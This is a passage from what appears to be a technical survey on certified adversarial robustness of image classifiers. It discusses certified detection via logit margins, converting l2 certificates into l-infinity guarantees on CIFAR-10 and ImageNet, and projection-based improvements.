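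logit margin(x̂) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖ − logit margin(x).

A successful attack of limited size must end at an input with a small logit margin. The defender doesn't know the original input x, but x's logit margin can't be negative, so refusing every input whose logit margin is at most √2 Lε catches every label-changing attack of size up to ε. For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71.

Certified detection is weaker than a certificate for the label because it guarantees only that the system gives the same answer under attack or refuses to answer. An attacker can make it refuse an image it would otherwise classify, and it also refuses clean images near the boundary. A clean image needs a certified radius above 2ε to be guaranteed an answer under every attack of size ε, since the attack can reduce the radius by ε and the system answers only if more than ε remains.

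Zhang and colleagues report that on SortNet their test caught every attack of size 0.5 while refusing 58.5% of clean images, compared with 86% when they refused every image with a certified radius below 0.5. This advantage is hard to explain, because by their formulas the certified radius is the logit margin divided by √2 L, so the two tests are the same and should refuse the same images.

For ordinary networks, which have no useful global constant, they estimate a local one from a slightly changed copy of the input. On a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, this method caught every attack in the main test, but it also rejected about 30% of clean images at ε = 0.1 and 93% at ε = 0.5. Adversarial training reduced the rejection rate at ε = 0.5 to about 30%, as we would expect if it moves the boundary away from the images.

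Zhang and colleagues describe 62–83% of these detections as formally certified, meaning that the local estimate was large enough for the proof to apply. But checking this requires the clean image, which only the experimenter has. The certified share also depends on the attack. At ε = 0.1, it fell from about 75% to 9% when the attacker took the detector into account, although the detector still caught every attack. A more cautious estimate of the constant raised the share to 78–98%. These test results are encouraging, but they are not lower bounds that hold against every attack.

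### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

Most of the robust accuracies for diffusion purification and adversarial training are measured at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a change within this limit can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate covers every such change only if its radius exceeds 1.74. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of R/√3,072, or R/55.4. The next table converts the results of the fine-tuned diffusion system.

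| Certified ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ margin | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2/255 | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.5/255 | 48.7% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 35.5% |

At 8/255 the certified accuracy must be below 35.5%, because it can only fall as the radius grows. Under attack at this radius, DiffPure keeps 42–47% accuracy and the best adversarially trained network in the earlier comparison keeps 70.7%. These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the certificates are compatible with them but can't confirm them.

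For a flat, randomly oriented boundary, the true ratio of the ℓ2 margin to the ℓ∞ margin is about 44, so dividing by 55.4 understates the ℓ∞ margin by only a fifth. But the divisor grows with the size of the image. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that gave 71.1% certified accuracy guarantees an ℓ∞ margin of 0.33/255, or a third of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

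A projection can reduce this loss. If Π removes part of every ℓ∞ change, the certificate only has to cover what is left. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for a classifier with Π in front,

ℓ∞ margin ≥ ℓ2 margin / ‖Π‖∞→2,

where ‖Π‖∞→2 is the greatest ℓ2 length that a change of ℓ∞ size 1 can have after projection. For a projection onto r of n dimensions, it lies between √r and √n. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard, so they developed a fast method for finding an upper bound. Using sparse principal components, they found a 600-dimensional projection for CIFAR-10 with a norm of at most 30.22, compared with 55.4 without projection. The same ℓ2 certificate then guarantees an ℓ∞ margin 1.8 times as large.

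Awasthi and colleagues limit the change to each coefficient of the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. The gain does not apply when the limit is on pixel values. Photographs differ greatly in overall brightness, so a subspace that fits them well has to contain a uniform brightening of the whole image, and the norm for any such subspace is the full 55.4. In the transform, the same brightening affects only one coefficient per colour, so a limit on each coefficient keeps it small. Raising every pixel of one colour by 8/255 changes the corresponding coefficient by about 1.0, or 32 times as much.
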